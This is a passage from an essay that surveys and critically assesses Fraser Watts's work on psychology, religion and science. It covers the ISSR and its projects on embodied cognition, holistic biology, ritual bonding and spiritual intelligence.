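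The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it would equally protect the claim that the stars influence a person's character, which nobody can disprove either. Researchers are willing to combine biological and social causes because they have independent evidence that both exist, whereas God's existence is in dispute. Watts shows that psychology doesn't rule God out, but that isn't a reason to include God in an explanation.

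He was more combative about the cognitive science of religion, a research programme that explains religious belief by general features of the human mind. Its researchers ask, for example, why people everywhere easily learn ideas of gods and ghosts. In one set of experiments, children aged three to six in four cultures distinguished what God knows from what their mothers know, even before they had a stable understanding of what their mothers know. If young children learn such ideas easily, that helps explain why religions spread.

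Watts supported a cognitive approach in principle. But he told Gibson in 2011 that researchers pursued it too narrowly, and that much of the work was "doctrinaire" because it assumed that religious belief was simply a mistake. He wanted psychologists to set aside the question of truth when they studied religion or atheism. In 2014 he and Turner edited *Evolution, Religion, and Cognitive Science*, a collection of critical and constructive essays on the field.

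Others have made similar complaints. In *The Dualistic, Discarnate Picture That Haunts the Cognitive Science of Religion*, Nikkel says that researchers in the field generally assert or assume that everything reduces to the physical, and describe the mind as detecting supernatural agents "where none exists". The philosopher Stepanenko finds that some of these researchers imply or openly claim that their work undermines the case for religious belief.

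Several of the field's founders have since rejected this picture of it. In *The cognitive science of religion*, White, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say that nobody developed the programme to support or attack religious claims. They write that explaining why belief in gods comes easily "does not challenge or affirm" the gods' existence, and that philosophers would need further arguments to draw a conclusion about it. White and colleagues do assume that religion uses the same mental processes as the rest of life, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it is special.

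Watts wanted researchers to leave the truth of religion open, and White and colleagues say that the science does leave it open, so the two sides agree on the principle. Their statement fairly describes what the evidence can show, but it doesn't refute Watts's complaint about what individual researchers assumed. Stepanenko gives some reason to think that Watts was right about at least some of them, though his claim to Gibson that this was so "for the most part" is harder to establish. Watts was also closer to the field than his criticism suggests, since he and Williams had argued in 1988 that religious knowing depends on the same processes as other kinds of knowing.

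Watts and cognitive scientists of religion disagree more deeply over how far to trust what believers say about themselves. Cognitive scientists of religion mostly study processes that people aren't aware of and so can't report. Watts accepted that people have an "extraordinary" capacity for self-deception, but thought believers' accounts too rich to ignore. Which of them is right depends on the question. Believers' accounts are poor evidence of why ideas about gods spread so easily, but they are hard to do without when studying what prayer means to the person praying.

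## The International Society for Science and Religion and later projects

Watts has done much of his later research through the ISSR. The idea for the society came from the advisory board of the John Templeton Foundation, and the foundation helped to fund its first years. The society began with 97 Fellows and held its first conference in Granada in August 2002, when the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made contact between faiths seem urgent. John Polkinghorne, its first president, said the organisers had chosen southern Spain partly because Jews, Christians and Muslims once mixed there. The ISSR now has over 400 Fellows, who join by invitation after peer review.

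The society began as a forum for discussion and later ran its own research. Niels Henrik Gregersen, a Danish theologian who became its president in 2023, describes this change in *ISSR After More than 20 Years*. Most of the early Fellows were physicists, biologists, philosophers or theologians, and they debated concepts and history. Later, more Fellows came from medicine and the social sciences, and the society began to apply for grants. Gregersen dates much of this to the presidency of Michael Reiss, a professor of science education and Anglican priest, and gives Watts a good deal of the credit. As Executive Secretary, Watts manages the society day to day. He also led or co-led at least four research projects in about ten years, which strengthened the society's finances. Gregersen counts him among the past presidents, although the society's official list does not.

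Wiseman and Watts (2022), in *Spiritual Intelligence*, already gave Executive Secretary as Watts's title, and the ISSR still lists him in the post.

### Embodied cognition

The first of these projects, on embodied cognition, began in April 2011, while Watts was still at Cambridge. He led it with a grant from the John Templeton Foundation, and Léon Turner was senior research associate. Theories of embodied cognition hold that the body and its surroundings shape how people think. The foundation's *Human Nature and Embodied Cognition* describes the project's question as how to reconcile scientific assumptions about our physical nature with religious ones about mind and soul.

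The team compared the theories with Buddhist, Jewish and Christian ideas of the person, held a conference at Loccum in 2012 and published articles from it in the journal *Zygon*. Daniel Weiss, for example, argued that the classical rabbis didn't separate body and soul in the way many Christians later did. ISSR's *Human Nature & Embodied Cognition* presents the theories as an alternative to both that separation and the view that people are nothing more than their physical parts. Watts's paper added that some kinds of thinking are more embodied than others, and that fast, intuitive thinking matters most in religion.

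Embodied cognition offers less support for the case against reductionism than this suggests. Watts accepted that it is compatible with physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical.

The project's publications included a book manuscript by Watts called *Embodied Spirituality*, probably an early version of *A Plea for Embodied Spirituality* (2021), in which he argued that the body has an especially important role in religious practice. *Is There 'Spiritual Intelligence'?* (Watts and Dorobantu, 2023) drew on the book and on related experiments. Patty Van Cappellen, a social psychologist, found that people associate upward, expansive postures with praise and downward ones with humility and reverence. That is good evidence that posture and religious feeling are linked, though it doesn't show that kneeling improves prayer. Watts also thought that the language of religious doctrine is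 often used for expression or chanting, whereas a scientist would use language to describe.

### Holistic biology

A second project, which began in May 2015, examined whether biology had become less reductionist and so easier to reconcile with theology. Watts thought that the successes of biochemistry had encouraged biologists to explain organisms from the bottom up and to neglect how wholes affect their parts. At a conference in 2017, the plant biologist Ottoline Leyser gave an example of such an effect. The condition of a whole plant helps determine what happens at any one point in it, so the plant can adapt to circumstances that its DNA doesn't specify.

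Watts (2017), in *The New Biology*, reported that the team eventually endorsed its starting assumption only with qualifications. He rejected attempts to explain behaviour by genes or neurones alone, but did not object to a determinism that allows for many interacting causes. He also thought biologists could keep looking for mechanisms, as long as they used the word to mean detailed explanations and didn't expect organisms to work like machines. Michael Ruse, the philosopher of biology who co-led the project, warned against assuming that holistic biology is friendlier to religion. Watts suggested that Calvinists, who believe in predestination, might be comfortable with a deterministic biology.

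Watts himself proposed that God influences the living world without controlling it, by making some outcomes more likely than others. As with his idea that people "tune" themselves to God, it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether God was influencing anything.

The project led to seven articles in *Zygon* and to *Rethinking Biology*, a collection that Watts edited with Reiss and Harris Wiseman. Researchers also tried out more holistic biology lessons in schools and measured pupils' attitudes to science and religion. *Rethinking Biology* is about the gap between biology and what the public hears of it. Blenkharn, who reviewed the book for the Royal Society of Biology, found it thought-provoking but couldn't predict how much difference it would make. He noted that it blames scientists more than journalists.

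Watts suspected that some people like simplistic biology because it seems to point away from religion. But he also said he welcomed holistic biology partly for theological reasons, so a similar suspicion can apply to him, though neither motive affects which biology is right.

### Religion and the social brain

The third project tested a theory of the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar. Monkeys and apes bond by grooming one another, which takes too long in a large group. In Dunbar's theory, early humans solved this by dancing together. Moving in time releases endorphins, the body's own opioids, which make people feel close to everyone in the group at once. The dancing also produced trances, and attempts to explain them grew into beliefs about another world. On this account, ritual long preceded doctrine. That appealed to Watts, who thought the cognitive science of religion too narrow.

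The Templeton Religion Trust's *Religion and the Social Brain* names Reiss as director and Watts as co-ordinator of the project, which the trust funded from April 2017 to February 2020. Researchers can't easily measure endorphins in the brain during a church service, so the team tested how much pain people could bear before and after one. Pain thresholds and feelings of closeness rose at Christian services in Britain and at Afro-Brazilian ones.

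*Blocking mu-opioid receptors inhibits social bonding in rituals* (Charles, Farias and colleagues, 2020) describes a more direct test using naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids. The researchers gave people either naltrexone or a placebo an hour before a yoga class in England, and ran a similar trial at an Umbanda ritual in São Paulo. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had taken which. The participants rated their bond with the group, including how close they felt to it and how much they trusted it. Compared with their ratings beforehand, those on naltrexone felt less bonded afterwards than those on the placebo.

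This design is much better than relying on pain thresholds, but the yoga study had only nine participants and the Umbanda study only 24. The yoga result is also weaker than Charles and colleagues report. They give a p-value of 0.012, but their test statistic (F = 4.05) corresponds to about 0.04.

The secular comparisons are harder for the theory to explain. *United on Sunday* (Charles, van Mulukom and colleagues, 2021) found that people at Sunday Assemblies, which resemble church services without God, grew closer to one another by about as much as Christians did at church. Yet according to ISSR's *Religion & the Social Brain*, pain thresholds at the secular services didn't change. Either people can bond in a ritual without releasing many endorphins, or pain thresholds are a poor measure of endorphins and the church results are weaker evidence for the theory. In a separate five-week study,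 spiritual yoga bonded people no more than secular yoga, although it made them feel more connected to "something beyond".

These experiments could not show that religion began with dancing. The project's historical evidence came from a new database of 85 hunter-gatherer societies, nearly all of which had religious specialists, many of them paid. Early religion may therefore have been more organised than many theories assume. The team also found some support for Dunbar's prediction that congregations stop growing at about 150 people unless they reorganise or start a new church. In *Religion and the Social Brain*, Watts described a plan for the project to end with a book by Dunbar, whose *How Religion Evolved and Why It Endures* came out in 2022.

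### Spiritual intelligence

In 1999 the American psychologist Robert Emmons proposed that spirituality is a kind of intelligence, a set of abilities that people use to solve problems and reach goals. Self-help writers eagerly took up the idea. Howard Gardner, whose theory of multiple intelligences treats skill with words and skill with numbers as separate abilities, did not accept Emmons's proposal.

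The ISSR joined the debate with a project that ran from October 2020 to July 2023. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Understanding Spiritual Intelligence* names the computer scientist Yorick Wilks as the project's director. Watts worked on the religious side with Rowan Williams. He also drafted the fullest statement of the group's position, a 2023 article with the theologian Marius Dorobantu.

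Watts and Dorobantu distinguish two claims. The strong one is that people have a separate spiritual intelligence. They test it against Gardner's eight criteria for a distinct intelligence and reject it. A distinct intelligence should have its own basis in the brain, but the most promising candidate, a brainstem region called the periaqueductal grey, is also involved in pain and altruism. A distinct intelligence should also have its own mental operations, as arithmetic does, but it is unclear what those operations would be in prayer. Two tasks that draw on the same intelligence should interfere with each other when someone does both at once, but nobody has shown this for spiritual tasks.

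Katarzyna Skrzypińska, a Polish psychologist, had come to the opposite conclusion, arguing in *Does Spiritual Intelligence (SI) Exist?* (2020) that spiritual intelligence meets most of Gardner's criteria. Some of her evidence is poor. She cites a "God spot" in the temporal lobe, which Wiseman and Watts reject, arguing that religion affects the whole of life and so involves almost the whole brain. She also takes a finding that spiritual intelligence scores don't correlate with IQ as a clue that the two are independent. But scores for something that wasn't an intelligence might not correlate with IQ either.

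Measurement is a further problem. One widely used questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I can control when I enter higher states of consciousness or awareness". It records what people believe about themselves, rather than setting them problems to solve as an IQ test does. *Is There a General Factor of Spiritual Intelligence?* (Atroszko, Skrzypińska and Balcerowska, 2021) reports the answers of 833 Polish adults to this questionnaire. The answers did not fit the theory that it measures one general ability with four components. The researchers then dropped the general ability from the model and removed eight of the 24 questions. They called the fit of the remaining four related components good, although it met only one of their four stated benchmarks, and warned that they were by then moulding the data to the model.

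Watts and Dorobantu are less critical of the questionnaires, which they describe as reliable. But they point out that nobody has shown that the scores measure something distinct from other intelligences or predict how well people perform at any task.

Dorobantu and Watts concede to the critics that people in spiritual life use the same intelligence as everyone else, but argue that these people use it in a distinctive way. In *Perspectives on Spiritual Intelligence*, a collection from the project, they define spiritual intelligence as "processing things differently, not processing different things" (Dorobantu and Watts, 2024).

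To explain the difference, Watts returned to Interacting Cognitive Subsystems and its two levels of meaning, stated and felt. He thinks that people today rely too much on stated meaning, and that spiritual practices give priority to felt meaning. Only the stated level has a direct route to speech, so mystics have to translate their insights before describing them, and may feel that the words miss the point even when they write at length. The felt level's link to the body would explain why people who practise mindfulness often concentrate on their breathing. In *Spiritual Intelligence*, Watts mentions that he applied the same model to the Jesus Prayer, a short prayer that Eastern Christians repeat many times. In his analysis, the repetition occupies the verbal mind just enough to keep it from wandering into argument, while the felt level takes in the gist.

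Watts and Dorobantu list six marks of spiritual intelligence. It is hard to put into words and closely tied to the body. It involves open-minded attention, like that of a birdwatcher who doesn't know what will turn up. It also involves looking for the same pattern in different places, as when Christians see new life coming out of death in both the crucifixion and baptism. Finally, it is relational and depends on taking part in something rather than observing it from outside.

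The weak claim is much more plausible, largely because it commits Watts and Dorobantu to much less. The six marks describe a style of thinking, whereas intelligence normally means something people can be better or worse at. The style is also not clearly spiritual, since Watts says it has much in common with aesthetic and moral intelligence. A good poet who never prays might show most of the marks. The method is also somewhat circular. Watts and Dorobantu describe how "spiritually mature" people think, but when they discussed spiritual prodigies they objected that judgements of spiritual giftedness are always subjective. The two-level model is the most promising part, because psychologists could test whether practised meditators rely more on felt meaning.

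Wiseman and Watts also say that until the late nineteenth century people generally thought of intelligence as something they took part in rather than owned, and they want to recover the assumption that spiritual intelligence is "more than a human power". They accept that psychology can't prove or disprove this assumption. A reader can therefore accept their account of the two levels without believing in a transcendent intelligence.

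### Artificial intelligence

Watts discussed computer intelligence in *Theology and Psychology* in 2002. When he returned to the subject in 2020, he mainly wanted to use computing to study religion. In ISSR's *Understanding Spiritual Intelligence* he wrote that computer models had made psychology more precise and might do the same for the study of the religious mind. He also thought that artificial intelligence had concentrated on analytical problem-solving and left out contemplation. With the anthropologist Beth Singler he edited *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His own contribution was on modelling spiritual practices with Interacting Cognitive Subsystems.

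His colleagues did the programming. William Clocksin wrote a model of friendship, and Wilks worked on a "spiritual companion" that people could talk to about their faith. In *Understanding Spiritual Intelligence*, Watts reported in late 2022 that people in a first trial had found it helpful to talk to what seemed to be a computer. A person was actually writing the replies, so the trial showed that people would accept such a conversation, but not that a program could provide a good one. A later version used the language model GPT-3 and drew on Watts's book *Living Deeply*. Watts thought such a program could supplement a human spiritual adviser but not fully replace one.

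### A changing field

Watts's next project is more practical and compares three religious and spiritual exercises. It began in September 2024 with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which Watts (2024) announced in *A New ISSR Research Grant from TWCF*. He observed that religious traditions often recommend such exercises because they are proper, whatever their effects, but that there is growing evidence that they improve well-being.

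In January 2025, Watts looked back in *Who is Working on Science and Religion?* at how the field had changed since the ISSR began. He saw less interest in reconciling science with religion or defending religion against scientific objections, and more in what the two could jointly contribute to problems such as the environmental crisis. He had also become more sceptical of the categories "science" and "religion", because each covers such varied things, though he still thought there were real differences between them.

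Watts saw no younger ISSR Fellows as scientifically distinguished as Polkinghorne, George Ellis and Brian Heap, who were all Fellows of the Royal Society and all served as presidents of the ISSR. But more people now had training in both science and theology, and many more young theologians took science seriously. The society had also gained computer scientists, environmental scientists and researchers who study religion itself.

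Watts was especially pleased by this last group because he had always tried to combine the psychology of religion with theology, and thought each could clarify the other. For example, theologians' statements about the Church often sound like descriptions, but comparing them with research on actual churches shows that theologians are using language in another way. This is a useful point, though it could also excuse theologians too easily, since some of their statements may simply be false.

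His evidence comes largely from the ISSR's own Fellows, so it is a better guide to the society than to the whole field. Funding may also explain part of the change. Watts says that the Templeton foundations now seem more willing to fund conceptual work in theology if it comes with empirical research, and that this gives the society a practical reason to encourage such work. Those foundations paid for the ISSR's projects on embodied cognition, the social brain and spiritual intelligence.

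He ended by hoping that the cognitive sciences would explain how scientific and religious thinking differ. Drawing on the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, he suggested that science relies heavily on "left-brain" thinking and religion on "right-brain" thinking, so that reconciling them is part of a wider human difficulty in co-ordinating the two. He admitted that this work had made only a small start. The contrast looks too neat, since scientists often start from a hunch and theologians have written long chains of argument.
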